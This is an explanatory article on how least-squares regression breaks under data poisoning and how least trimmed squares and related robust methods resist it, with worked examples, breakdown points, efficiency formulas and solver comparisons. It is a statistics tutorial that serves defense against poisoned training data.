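# Trimmed and robust regression compared with least squares when an adversary adds training points

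## What do added points do to a least-squares fit?

Regression is a family of statistical methods for predicting one number, the response, from others, called inputs, covariates or features. For example, it can predict a patient's drug dose from age and weight, or the price of a house from its floor area. Linear regression predicts the response with a weighted sum of the inputs. Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, recommends trying it first even when the true relation is far from linear.

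A learner fits such a model to training points, each pairing some inputs with an observed response. Some of those points may come from people who want the model to fail. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of medical models that update on readings from many patients' devices, where anyone who controls a few devices can submit false readings. Security researchers call this data poisoning. A point the adversary chose is a poisoned point, and a point from the process the learner wants to model is a true sample, or clean point.

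A naive learner fits all the points by least squares. A trimmed learner fits only the h points with the smallest losses. Other robust methods keep every point but limit how much each one can affect the fit. Trimming and these other methods are designed to reduce the damage that poisoned points do to a naive learner. A short formula gives that damage exactly.

### Residuals, leverage and the objective

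With a single input x, a linear model predicts a + bx, where a is the intercept and b the slope. With several inputs it is easier to write each point's inputs as a vector x whose first entry is 1, the coefficients as a vector β, and the prediction as xᵀβ. The residual of a point is its observed response minus the prediction. Least squares picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared residuals:

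Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)²

Least squares squares each residual, so a residual of 8 adds 64 to the sum, as much as 256 residuals of 0.5. Minimising the sum therefore shortens one very long residual even when this makes the fit somewhat less accurate on many ordinary points.

Setting the derivatives of the sum to zero gives the normal equations, XᵀXβ̂ = Xᵀy, where the rows of the matrix X are the input vectors and y lists the responses. If XᵀX has an inverse, the solution is β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Many learners also regularise, which means adding a penalty on large coefficients. Ridge regression, for instance, adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. These learners still count as naive, because the penalty does not depend on which points might be bad.

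Leverage describes how far a point's inputs lie from the bulk of the inputs, and so how strongly the point can pull the fit. For point i it is

hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ

(An h with a subscript is a leverage, unlike the plain h above, which counts points.) Ding shows that the leverage of a training point lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the point's distance from the centre of the inputs, measured relative to their spread. It also equals the rate at which the fitted value at point i changes with that point's own response, so with a leverage of 0.3, raising yᵢ by 1 raises the prediction there by 0.3. The average leverage is the number of coefficients divided by the number of points, and *Insufficient Statistics Perturbation* (Brown, Hayase and colleagues, 2024) cites a common rule of thumb that flags any point with leverage above two or three times that average.

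Leverage depends only on the inputs, so a point far out along the x-axis has high leverage even if it lies exactly on the line and does no harm.

### Three threat models

Here n is the number of true samples, p is the number of poisoned points, and N = n + p is the total. Many statistics texts instead use p for the number of inputs. The rules for what the adversary may do with its p points vary between papers, but most papers use one of three versions.

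Jagielski and colleagues study an adversary that can add training points but cannot change the true samples, which is the setting closest to the practical concern. The adversary chooses both the inputs and the responses of its points, within the range that the training data cover, and aims to make predictions worse in general. It knows the training data and the learning algorithm in their white-box scenario, but must use a substitute data set in place of the training data in their black-box scenario.

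A stronger adversary can replace true samples. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, call this the strong contamination model. The adversary inspects the N samples and replaces up to εN of them with arbitrary points, so the learner gains bad data and also loses good data that the adversary chooses.

In the oldest version, which Peter Huber proposed in 1964, the adversary chooses a distribution without seeing the data. Each point comes from that distribution with probability ε and from the true process with probability 1 − ε. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out that the number of bad points is then random, with an average of εN. With N = 12 and ε = 1/6, the average is two, but the chance of exactly two is about 30%, the chance of none is about 11%, and the chance of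 four or more is about 12%.

*Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) weakens the adversary in another way. It studies a special case of Huber's model in which the adversary can see the inputs but can corrupt only the responses.

An adversary that sees the sample is at least as powerful as one that does not. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* that, for added points, random subsampling removes nearly all of this advantage. If an algorithm works under Huber's model, where the adversary does not see the sample, it works nearly as well on a random subsample of a larger sample to which the adversary has added points after seeing it. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) extends the equivalence to other kinds of corruption, including the removal of points. Without subsampling,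 a guarantee under Huber's model does not automatically carry over to the same learner run on the whole poisoned set. Blanc and colleagues mention a feature-selection procedure that often fails when the adversary sees the data but succeeds otherwise.

Papers also report the amount of poison in two ways, and it is easy to mix them up. The contamination fraction is ε = p/N, the poisoned share of everything the learner sees. Others quote α = p/n, the number of poisoned points per true sample. The conversions are

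ε = α/(1 + α) and α = ε/(1 − ε).

Adding two points to ten true samples gives α = 20% but ε = 2/12, or 16.7%. The two measures are nearly equal at small values but diverge at larger ones. An adversary that adds as many points as there are true samples has α = 100% and ε = 50%. Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier work rarely considered a contamination fraction above 20%, which corresponds to α = 25%.

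### The effect of one added point

Suppose the learner has fitted β̂ to the true samples, and the adversary now adds a single point with inputs x_c and response y_c. Let r = y_c − x_cᵀβ̂ be the residual of the new point against the clean fit. The new coefficients β′ solve the normal equations with one more term on each side:

(XᵀX + x_c x_cᵀ)β′ = Xᵀy + x_c y_c

Replace Xᵀy by XᵀXβ̂, and y_c by x_cᵀβ̂ + r. The right-hand side becomes (XᵀX + x_c x_cᵀ)β̂ + x_c r, and so

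β′ − β̂ = (XᵀX + x_c x_cᵀ)⁻¹ x_c r

One step remains, to get rid of the awkward inverse. Let h_c = x_cᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_c be the leverage of the new point measured against the true samples. Multiplying (XᵀX + x_c x_cᵀ) by (XᵀX)⁻¹x_c gives x_c(1 + h_c), which means that the inverse applied to x_c is (XᵀX)⁻¹x_c divided by 1 + h_c. Hence

β′ − β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹x_c · r/(1 + h_c)

The result is old. Ding presents an equivalent form as the Gauss updating formula, a way to refit as data arrive one point at a time. The step with the inverse is a case of the Sherman–Morrison formula. h_c has no upper limit because it compares an outside point with the true samples. Once the point is added to the training set, its ordinary leverage is h_c/(1 + h_c), which stays below 1.

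In the formula, the change in each coefficient is proportional to the residual r. An adversary that can choose any response can therefore move the fit arbitrarily far with one point, however many true samples there are. More true samples enlarge XᵀX and reduce the effect of a given r, but the adversary can compensate by choosing a larger r. A ridge penalty of fixed weight λ doesn't prevent this. It replaces XᵀX with XᵀX + λI, where I is the identity matrix, which also reduces the effect of a given r, but the change in each coefficient is still proportional to r.

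The inputs x_c settle where the movement shows up. The prediction at any input x shifts by

xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_c · r/(1 + h_c)

At the added point's own inputs, the prediction moves by r · h_c/(1 + h_c), which is a fraction h_c/(1 + h_c) of the gap between the original fit and the new point. The fit barely moves there when h_c is near zero and passes almost through the point when h_c is large. Brown and colleagues needed to know how much one record can change a regression in order to protect the privacy of the people in the data. They state that, in general, leverage and the size of the residual "exactly determine" how sensitive the solution is to adding or removing a point, and that this sensitivity has no bound without restrictions on the data.

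### Ten true samples and two poisoned points

A small data set makes the formula concrete. There are ten true samples, two at each x in {−2, −1, 0, 1, 2}, with responses y = x + 0.5 and y = x − 0.5. The adversary adds two points, both at (2, −6). These are the sums that a straight-line fit needs:

| | Points | Σx | Σy | Σx² | Σxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True samples | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
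| Added at (2, −6) | 2 | 4 | −12 | 8 | −24 |
| All points | 12 | 4 | −12 | 28 | −4 |

On the true samples the normal equations are 10a = 0 and 20b = 20, and the fit is y = x. On all twelve points they are

12a + 4b = −12
4a + 28b = −4

The solution is a = −1 and b = 0, so the fitted line is y = −1, which no longer shows any relation between x and y.

The one-point formula gives the same answer. The clean fit predicts 2 at x = 2, so each poisoned point has r = −6 − 2 = −8. Its leverage against the true samples is h_c = 1/10 + 4/20 = 0.3. Adding k copies of a point is the same as adding one point with weight k, which changes r/(1 + h_c) to kr/(1 + kh_c). With two copies, this factor is −16/1.6 = −10. It multiplies the vector (XᵀX)⁻¹x_c = (1/10, 2/20) = (0.1, 0.1), so the intercept and the slope both fall by 1, from (0, 1) to (−1, 0). A single copy would lower each by 0.62.

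Least squares gives the poor line y = −1 because its sum of squared residuals over all twelve points is 82.5, compared with 130.5 for y = x. The two poisoned points contribute 128 of that 130.5. On the true samples alone, y = −1 fits worse, with a mean squared residual of 3.25 compared with 0.25 for y = x.

The poisoned points do not stand out by their inputs either. Their leverage is about 0.19, lower than the 0.29 of the true samples at x = −2, and none of the twelve points reaches twice the average leverage of 0.17. A trimmed learner works from residuals like those from the poisoned line. The poisoned points have residuals of −5 from that line, the largest in magnitude, though one true sample at x = 2 has a residual of 3.5.

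The next table shows how the effect of one point added by the adversary depends on its leverage. The point's residual against the clean fit is −8 in every case.

| Input of the added point | h_c | Change in intercept | Change in slope | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | −0.73 | 0 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.62 | −0.62 | 23% |
| 10 | 5.1 | −0.13 | −0.66 | 84% |

A point at the centre lowers the whole line without changing its slope. A point at the edge tilts the line, so prediction error grows with distance on that side. With the residual held fixed, a point at x = 10 pulls the line most of the way to itself but changes the slope hardly more than a point at x = 2 does, so extreme leverage helps the adversary less than one might expect. In practice, the adversary is more likely to face a limit on the response than on the residual. If it cannot go below y = −6, it can still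 get a residual of −16 at x = 10, which lowers the slope by 1.31.

Limiting the response helps the learner by bounding the error. Suppose the learner rejects any response outside the range of the true samples, from −2.5 to 2.5. Two added points at (2, −2.5), each with r = −4.5, then change the fit to y = −0.56 + 0.44x, whose slope is still less than half of what it should be. Jagielski and colleagues also confined their adversary to the range of the data, but their attacks still raised the mean squared error by a factor of 155.7 over unpoisoned models in one comparison. In a case study on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the poisoned model changed the doses of three quarters of the patients by an average of 93%. These 2018 results come from attacks optimized to do damage, and careless errors in data would rarely do as much.

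Replacing points does more damage than adding them. If the adversary overwrites the two true samples at x = 2 with (2, −6) instead of adding to them, the fit becomes y = −1.6 − 0.6x, and the slope has the wrong sign. Part of the difference comes from the larger contamination fraction (two points in ten rather than two in twelve). The rest comes from losing the two true samples that most directly offset the poisoned points.

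### Breakdown point, efficiency and contamination bias

The breakdown point is the smallest contaminated share that can drive an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. David Donoho and Peter Huber defined it for finite samples in 1983, in one version for added points and another for replaced points. *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) gives both. A single added point (p = 1) can break least squares, so its breakdown point in the first version is 1/(n + 1), which is 1/11 for the ten-point set and 1/1001 for a thousand true samples. In the replacement version it is one over the sample size, as *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (2022) reports. Both values approach zero as the sample grows, so no positive share of poison is safe.

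Minimising the sum of absolute residuals instead of squared residuals does not raise the breakdown point, according to *Least sum of squares of trimmed residuals regression* (2022). This method is the natural way to extend the median to regression, but it loses the median's breakdown point of about 50% because regression data have inputs as well as outputs. An adversary can add a point with an input so extreme, and therefore so much leverage, that the line has to follow it.

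Efficiency measures an estimator's precision relative to least squares on clean data, when no adversary has added points. It is the variance of least squares divided by the variance of the estimator, so an estimator with 50% efficiency needs about twice as many samples to be as precise as least squares. Least squares is a demanding benchmark because, by the Gauss–Markov theorem, no other linear unbiased estimator has a smaller variance when the errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In the example, a learner that kept only one of the two true samples at each x as a precaution, choosing without regard to the responses, would halve Σx² from 20 to 10. This would double the variance of the slope, so the learner's efficiency would be 50%.

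Contamination bias is the error from poisoned points that remains however many samples the learner collects. If the ten true samples and the two poisoned points were each repeated a thousand times, every sum in the table would grow by a factor of a thousand and the normal equations would have the same solution. The learner would still fit the wrong line, y = −1, and with 12,000 points the estimate would be very precise.

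No method escapes this kind of error altogether. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why in the simplest case, the estimation of the mean of a normal distribution with known variance. Take two such distributions whose means differ by an amount proportional to ε. The adversary can choose one noise distribution to mix with the first and another to mix with the second so that the two mixtures are identical. Even an unlimited sample cannot then tell the learner which mean is the true one, and an error of order ε is unavoidable. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, show both kinds of error in a single bound. The trimmed mean drops the k largest and k smallest values and averages the others. If an adversary replaces a share ε of N values from a distribution with standard deviation σ, then with probability 1 − δ, and for a suitable k, the error of the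 trimmed mean is at most a constant times

σ√ε + σ√(log(4/δ)/N)

Going from a thousand values to a hundred thousand divides the second term by ten. The first term does not move.

An estimator can do well on one of these three measures and badly on another. Least squares, for example, has full efficiency but a breakdown point of zero. A high breakdown point means only that the error stays finite, and a finite error can be large. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately, keeps the 50% breakdown point of the ordinary median. But Diakonikolas and Kane note that its error can reach the order of ε√d in d dimensions, where the best possible is of order ε. In a hundred dimensions, its error can be about ten times the best possible, even when contamination is far below the breakdown point.

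## How does a trimmed learner choose what to discard?

A trimmed learner could identify the poisoned points by their large residuals if it had a good fit, but getting a good fit by least squares requires removing those points first. Since it starts with neither a good fit nor the identity of the poisoned points, it solves for the fit and the set of points to keep together, in one minimisation problem.

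### Least trimmed squares

Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, proposed least trimmed squares, or LTS, as a remedy for the zero breakdown point of least squares. The learner fixes a number h and then searches for the coefficients β and the set S of h points that minimise

Σ_{i∈S} (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)²

For any given β, the best S is the h points with the smallest squared residuals. The learner can therefore look for the β that minimizes the sum of the h smallest squared residuals. When h = N, it discards nothing, and the method is ordinary least squares.

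For a fixed set S of h points, the sum of squares is a smooth bowl over the coefficients β, and the normal equations give its lowest point. At each β, the trimmed objective equals the lowest of the bowls for all possible sets. There are 66 bowls for 12 points with h = 10, and about 2.4 × 10²³ for 100 points with h = 75. The bottoms of several bowls can be local minima of the trimmed objective, but only the lowest is the LTS solution.

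*Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (Meng, Gómez and Mazumder, 2026) uses a variant that does not fix h. A point with residual r adds r²/2 to the objective if it is kept and a constant μ if it is discarded, so the learner discards it when |r| exceeds √(2μ). The paper also adds a ridge penalty. Without that penalty, any μ between 0.25 and 20 makes the learner discard exactly the two poisoned points in the ten-point example with two points added at (2, −6). Choosing μ requires a rough idea of how large a clean point's residual can be, rather than a guess at how many points are bad.

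### How many points to keep

The choice of h sets the breakdown point. Suppose p of the N data points are poisoned, with p at most N − h. Then at least h true samples remain, and fitting h of them gives a sum of squared residuals C that does not depend on the poison. The best trimmed fit has a sum of at most C. It may keep some poisoned points, but it also keeps at least h − p true samples, each with a squared residual of at most C. If these samples are enough to determine the coefficients, the fit cannot move arbitrarily far.

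A model with d coefficients needs d such samples (barring degenerate cases, such as two samples with the same x when the model is a line). There are always that many if h is at least (N + d)/2. With one more poisoned point, p = N − h + 1, every set of h points contains some poison, and one poisoned point is enough to break a least-squares fit. The breakdown point is therefore

(N − h + 1)/N

Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Least Trimmed Squares Regression with Missing Values and Cellwise Outliers*, give the same value for LTS and for their own extension of it. An h just above N/2 gives the highest possible value, about 50%. They call h = 0.75N, which gives about 25%, the typical choice unless the data are massively contaminated. By default, an LTS program distributed by PhysioNet, an archive of medical data and code, keeps about 75% of the points, while RobPy, a Python library for robust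 statistics, keeps half.

With twelve points and a straight line, h = 7 withstands five poisoned points, h = 9 withstands three and h = 10 withstands two. The learner rarely knows the right h, and in this example setting it too high does much more damage than setting it too low. With h = 9, the exact LTS solution discards both poisoned points and one true sample, which moves the intercept and slope of y = x by only 0.07 each. With h = 11, it has to keep one of the poisoned points, and the line becomes y = −0.62 + 0.38x.

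A small h is also risky, because a few points can lie close to a line by accident. *Least sum of squares of trimmed residuals regression*, which proposes a rival to LTS, gives an example with seven points, five of which rise from left to right while the other two lie apart on the lower right. With h = 4, the trimmed sum of squares is 4.75 for the flat line y = 0 and 4.86 for y = x, so the flat line is the better fit under the LTS objective.

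### The alternating algorithm

Nobody tries all the sets when there are 10²³ of them. Most learners alternate between the two unknowns:

1. Start from some fit, for example to all the points or to a random subset.
2. Compute the residuals of all N points from the current fit.
3. Keep the h points with the smallest squared residuals.
4. Refit by least squares on the kept points.
5. Stop if the kept set is the same as in the previous round. Otherwise go back to step 2.

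Step 2 also includes the discarded points, so a true sample that the learner discards in one round can return in the next. Permanently deleting outliers after a single fit does not allow this.

The objective never rises from one round to the next. Step 3 keeps the coefficients fixed and picks the set of points with the smallest total squared error. Step 4 keeps that set fixed and uses least squares to pick the coefficients with the smallest total, so neither step can increase it. Jagielski and colleagues use this argument to prove that their version always stops. There are finitely many sets of h points, each with one least-squares total, so the algorithm cannot return to an earlier set while the total falls in every round. The argument also holds with a ridge penalty if the learner counts the penalty in the total. The number of possible sets is a very loose limit on the number of rounds,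 and in their experiments the algorithm needed a few dozen at most.

In the ten-point example with two poisoned points, the learner starts from the naive fit, y = −1, and keeps h = 10 points. The poisoned points have the largest residuals (−5 each, against at most 3.5 in absolute value for a true sample), so the learner discards them and keeps all ten true samples, whose squared residuals from y = −1 sum to 32.5. Refitting gives y = x, the same line least squares would give without the poisoned points, and lowers the sum to 2.5. In the next round the poisoned points have residuals of −8 and the true samples have residuals of ±0.5, so the learner keeps the same ten points and stops.

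### Local minima

The argument about the falling objective shows that the algorithm stops. It does not show that the algorithm stops at the best fit.

Suppose that, with the same twelve points, the learner starts from a subset that leaves out the two true samples at x = 2. The least-squares line through the other ten points is y = −1.6 − 0.6x, the same wrong-signed line that results when an adversary overwrites those two samples. The poisoned points have residuals of −3.2 from this line, and the largest residual among the other kept points is 3.7. The two true samples at x = 2 fit worst, with residuals of 5.3 and 4.3, so the learner discards them again and stops at once. The sum of squared residuals over the kept points is 53.2, compared with 2.5 for y = x.

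This line is a local minimum. The largest kept residual is 3.7 and the smallest discarded one is 4.3, so a small change in the line does not change the kept set. Near this line, the objective is therefore the least-squares objective for that set, which the line minimizes.

In this example, 64 of the 66 possible starting subsets of ten points lead to y = x, and only two lead to the wrong line. With higher leverage, many more do. If the two poisoned points are at (10, −6) instead, the naive fit to all twelve points is y = −0.29 − 0.43x. This line passes close enough to the poisoned points that their residuals are only −1.4, while the true samples at (2, 2.5) and (−2, −2.5) have residuals of 3.6 and −3.1. The learner discards those two true samples, refits to get y = −0.2 − 0.5x, and stops with both poisoned points still in the set. Its slope is now slightly worse than the naive learner's. The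 exact LTS solution is still y = x, with a trimmed sum of squared residuals of 2.5, compared with 24.6 for the line the learner found.

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, analyze the alternating algorithm for linear and related models in which the bad points have arbitrary responses but ordinary inputs. They assume that every large subset of the inputs is well spread out, that the share of clean points is high enough, and that the learner keeps a smaller share of the points than the clean share. They prove that each round then at least halves the distance between the current coefficients and the true ones, apart from a noise term that does not vanish as the sample grows. The result does not cover the points at x = 10, because the adversary chose their inputs as well as their responses.

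### Three versions

Since the result depends on the starting point, the main versions of the algorithm differ mostly in how they start.

The best-known algorithm is FAST-LTS, which Rousseeuw and Van Driessen (2006) present in *Computing LTS Regression for Large Data Sets*. They call one round of ranking and refitting a concentration step, or C-step. According to *A Fast Algorithm for S-Regression Estimates*, FAST-LTS applies this step to many candidate fits from random subsamples, and each step brings a candidate closer to a solution. To save time, the algorithm drops poor candidates early. Rousseeuw and Van Driessen state that it typically finds the exact LTS fit on small data sets, and is more accurate than earlier algorithms and faster by orders of magnitude on larger ones.

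Jagielski and colleagues designed TRIM, a version of trimmed regression, to defend against poisoning. It takes the number of poisoned points as an input and keeps h = n points. Shen and Sanghavi's iterative trimmed loss minimisation replaces the squared residual with any loss that the learner can compute for each point, so it also applies to neural networks.

| Version | Start | Refit | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
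| FAST-LTS, with RobPy's defaults | 500 random subsets | Least squares | Two C-steps for each start, then the best ten continue |
| TRIM | One random subset of n points | Linear regression, with or without a penalty | When the loss no longer changes |
| Iterative trimmed loss minimisation | Optionally, the fit to all points | Any training procedure, such as gradient steps | After a set number of rounds |

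A learner that refits with only a few gradient steps may not reach the least-squares solution for the points it kept, so the guarantee that the objective never rises doesn't automatically hold.

The size of the starting subset matters because small subsets are far more likely to be free of poison. A random subset of n points almost always contains poison. In the twelve-point example, only one of the 66 such subsets is clean, so TRIM depends on its later rounds to remove the poison it starts with. Two points are enough to determine a line, and 45 of the 66 pairs in the example contain no poison. In five of those pairs, both points have the same x, so they don't determine a line. With the poisoned points at (10, −6), where starting from the naive fit fails, each of the other 40 pairs leads to y = x after one round.

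This advantage fades as the number of coefficients grows, because a subset large enough to determine them all is less likely to be clean. At a contamination fraction of 20%, about 1.2% of random subsets of 20 points are clean, so 500 starts include about six clean ones. For 50 coefficients, the chance that at least one of 500 starts is clean is below 1%. A start that includes a few poisoned points can still lead to a good fit, as the example shows.

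### Exact solutions

To be certain that it has found the global minimum, a trimmed learner has to prove that no other solution has a lower loss. Meng and colleagues cite a 2006 proof that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. They also point out that the good statistical properties of least trimmed squares (LTS) belong to the global minimum, and a worse solution may lack them. The error guarantee that Jagielski and colleagues prove for trimming also applies to the global minimum, but TRIM may stop at a local one.

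One classical way to search is to decide for each point whether to keep it, which gives up to 2ᴺ combinations. The other is to search the space of coefficients. In the variant with a penalty μ, each point divides that space into three regions: one where the fit is close enough to keep the point, one where it passes too far above, and one where it passes too far below. Together, the boundaries for all the points divide the space into a number of regions that grows like Nᵈ. The kept set is constant within each region, so the learner can solve one least-squares problem per region and choose the best solution. This is practical for two coefficients, but Meng and colleagues know of no practical implementation for three or more.

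Their own method combines the two ideas in a branch-and-bound search. The search picks a point whose status is unclear and splits the problem into three cases: keep the point, discard it as too high, or discard it as too low. It computes a lower bound on the objective for each case and abandons the case if the bound is worse than the best fit found so far. It also abandons any combination of decisions that no single set of coefficients could produce. On one real data set with 86 points and 7 features, there could in theory be about 10⁹ regions, but a commercial solver using their formulation finished after about 15,000 cases.

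Earlier exact methods of this kind could handle about 100 points and 10 features. The next table gives the new solver's average time on synthetic data sets with ten outliers each. The solver stops once it has proved that its solution is within 1% of the best possible objective.

| Points | 10 features | 20 features | 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 s | 3.6 s | 12.9 s |
| 2,000 | 6.3 s | 10.0 s | 53.4 s |
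| 5,000 | 35.7 s | 49.2 s | 750.6 s |

With 5,000 points and 20 features, no competing approach reached the 1% mark within an hour.

These conditions are favourable, however. Ten outliers among 5,000 points is 0.2% contamination, compared with the 20% that Jagielski and colleagues tested. The outliers were also large and affected only the responses, and the data had little noise. Meng and colleagues varied these settings for 2,000 points and 20 features, and found that performance fell with more than 15 outliers, a weaker ridge penalty or more noise. When they cut the signal-to-noise ratio from 50 to 20, the solver finished only one of ten data sets within an hour, and at a ratio of 10 it finished none. An adversary that places its points close to the true samples would create similarly hard problems.

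Results on real data were also mixed. The solver handled seven smaller data sets in 1 to 129 seconds each, including one with 1,573 points and 4 features. It did not reach the 1% mark within the hour on any of six larger ones, while a commercial solver using the same formulation did so on two. One of the four that neither could solve has only 323 points and 4 features, so difficulty does not depend on size alone.

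In the same experiments, Meng and colleagues compared the alternating algorithm with their solver on all 13 real data sets, discarding between 5 and 20 points. The solver found a strictly lower objective in more than half of the cases. The difference was above 1% in more than a tenth of them, and the largest was about 30%. The quick alternating algorithm therefore usually comes close, but these data sets had no adversary, and a lower objective does not always mean better predictions.

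### Single bad entries

All these methods keep or discard whole points, so discarding a point with one bad entry also discards its good ones. With many inputs, there may be too few clean points to form a majority, whatever the choice of h. For example, if 5% of the entries in each of 20 input columns are wrong, at random positions, about 64% of the points contain at least one wrong entry.

Raymaekers and Rousseeuw's method, cellwise least trimmed squares, checks single entries, which they call cells. It first cleans the inputs without using the responses. It estimates the typical value of each input and how the inputs vary together, flags entries that do not fit this pattern, and replaces each with a prediction from the other entries of the same point. It fills in missing values the same way. Then it runs ordinary least trimmed squares (LTS) on the repaired data to deal with bad responses.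 If LTS keeps h = 0.75N of the N points, the coefficients stay finite even when up to a quarter of the entries in every column are arbitrary, and these entries can be spread over all the points. The method withstands the same share of entirely bad points as ordinary LTS.

The method can also repair the inputs of a new point before predicting, which earlier cellwise methods did not do. In simulations with 20% bad entries, its error was largest when those entries were only moderately wrong, and fell when they were extreme enough to be obvious.

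Raymaekers and Rousseeuw also tried the method on cancer death rates in 3,047 US counties, where some records listed a median age of 400 years or more. Least squares estimated the effect of median age at −0.01, or practically zero. The cellwise method estimated it at −0.73. After they removed the impossible records by hand, least squares gave −0.61.

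## What does discarding true samples cost?

A trimmed learner discards N − h points however many are poisoned. If fewer than N − h are poisoned, or if some poisoned points fit well enough to be kept, the learner discards true samples. Losing them makes the fit less precise, and biases it when they lie mostly on one side of the fit. The learner can also discard the few samples that show how the response behaves at rarely observed inputs.

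### Variance on clean data

The loss of precision has a simple formula when the noise is normal. Suppose the model has only an intercept, so the learner estimates a mean from N normal values with true mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If it keeps a share κ of the values, it ends up with those between m − q and m + q, where m is its estimate. In a large sample, q is the number for which a share κ of standard normal values lies between −q and q.

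The estimate m is the average of the values in this window, so the residuals in the window sum to zero. Let S be the sum of the values between −q and q, divided by N. Moving the window from 0 to a small m changes this quantity in two ways. Every kept residual falls by m, which subtracts κm. At the upper edge, a share φ(q)m of the values enters with residuals near q, where φ is the normal density. At the lower edge the same share leaves, with residuals near −q. The two edges together add 2qφ(q)m. Hence

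S − κm + 2qφ(q)m = 0, so m = S/(κ − 2qφ(q))

The variance of S is 1/N times the integral of u²φ(u) from −q to q. Integration by parts shows that this integral is also κ − 2qφ(q). The variance of m is therefore 1/N divided by κ − 2qφ(q). Least squares has a variance of 1/N, and so

efficiency = κ − 2qφ(q)

The same factor applies to every regression coefficient if the noise does not depend on the inputs and no small group of points dominates them.

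| Share kept | q | Efficiency | Variance relative to least squares | The same, if the deletion were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.58 | 91.6% | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 72.1% | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 56.1% | 1.78 | 1.11 |
| 75% | 1.15 | 27.6% | 3.62 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 7.1% | 14.0 | 2.00 |

With the common choice h = 0.75N, trimmed regression on clean data is therefore about as precise as least squares on a little over a quarter of the same data. For the last row, *Reweighted least trimmed squares* (Čížek, 2010) gives an efficiency of 8%, close to the 7.1% from the formula.

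Discarding 10% of the points at random raises the variance by a factor of 1.11, because the learner has 10% fewer points. Discarding the 10% with the largest residuals raises it by a factor of 1.78, because the window of kept points moves with the estimate. If the estimate is too high by chance, the learner discards more low values and fewer high ones, which reinforces the error. With 90% kept, the edge term 2qφ(q) is 0.34, so a chance imbalance of S = 0.01 produces an error of 0.01/(0.90 − 0.34) = 0.018.

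The ordinary trimmed mean discards a fixed number of values from each end, so it does not have this problem. Removing 5% from each end of a normal sample raises the estimate's variance by a factor of only 1.03, although it discards as many values as LTS does when it keeps 90%. Dhar and Chaudhuri compare the two methods at a breakdown point of 50% in *A Comparison of Robust Estimators Based on Two Types of Trimming*. At that breakdown point, the trimmed mean becomes the median, which has an efficiency of 64% on normal data, compared with 7% for LTS.

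*Asymptotics for the least trimmed squares estimator* (Zuo, 2022) gives a variance formula for LTS that omits the edge term from the denominator. For a learner that keeps half of the points, the formula gives 0.29 times the variance of least squares. This cannot be right, because no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than least squares when the noise is normal.

A learner makes the same mistake if it trims and then reports the usual standard error from the kept points. With 90% of the points kept, that standard error is about 0.83/√N, but the true one is 1.34/√N. Čížek warns more generally that removing outliers and then applying least squares gives biased standard errors.

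The table describes clean data. If the data instead contain exactly N − h outliers, all well beyond the true samples, LTS discards only the outliers and gives the same fit as least squares on the true samples. Berenguer-Rico, Johansen and Nielsen (2019) study such a model in *A model where the Least Trimmed Squares estimator is maximum likelihood*, with every outlier outside the range of the h good observations. Klooster and Nielsen (2025) argue in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* that an estimator with low efficiency on clean data may still be preferable on contaminated data. Their argument is sound for gross errors and a correct h, but an adversary has no reason to put its points where they are so easy to separate.

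### Bias from one-sided deletion

With symmetric noise and no adversary, LTS discards about as many points above the fit as below it, so the deletions do not bias the fit. Deleting points from only one side causes bias: if a normal sample loses its top 10%, the mean of the rest is lower by σφ(1.28)/0.9, or 0.195σ. This error does not shrink with more data, and with 1,000 samples it is nearly six times the standard error of the remaining mean.

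Heavier tails make the bias worse, but a bounded variance still limits it. Suppose the learner loses a share ε of a distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². Let d be the mean of the lost part and k the mean of the rest. Then εd + (1 − ε)k = 0, and the variance is at least εd² + (1 − ε)k². Substituting for d gives σ² ≥ k²(1 − ε)/ε, and so

|k| ≤ σ√(ε/(1 − ε))

Discarding a fraction ε = 10% of the samples can shift the mean by at most 0.333σ. The shift is this large when 10% of the values are at 3σ and the rest are at −0.333σ, because discarding the top 10% moves the mean from 0 to −0.333σ.

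| Share lost from the top | Shift of the mean, normal data | Largest possible shift, bounded variance only |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.027σ | 0.101σ |
| 5% | 0.109σ | 0.229σ |
| 10% | 0.195σ | 0.333σ |
| 25% | 0.424σ | 0.577σ |

The effect of discarding true samples differs most between normal and heavy-tailed data when few points are removed. Losing 1% of a normal sample hardly changes its mean, but a few very large values can account for much of the mean of a heavy-tailed sample.

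Skewed noise can make a trimmed learner delete points from only one side, even without an adversary. If the noise follows an exponential distribution with standard deviation 1, the largest residuals are all on the upper side. A learner that keeps 90% of the points then discards only high values, and its estimate of the mean is 0.26 too low. In a regression, this error shifts the intercept if the noise has the same distribution at every input. If the spread of the noise grows with x, the error affects the slope too.

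### Resilience

The size of the deletion bias also determines how well a learner can cope with added points. In *Resilience*, Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) call a data set resilient if no small deletion can move its mean far. Formally, a set is resilient around a point μ, with bound s and deletion fraction η, if every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − η of its points has a mean within distance s of μ.

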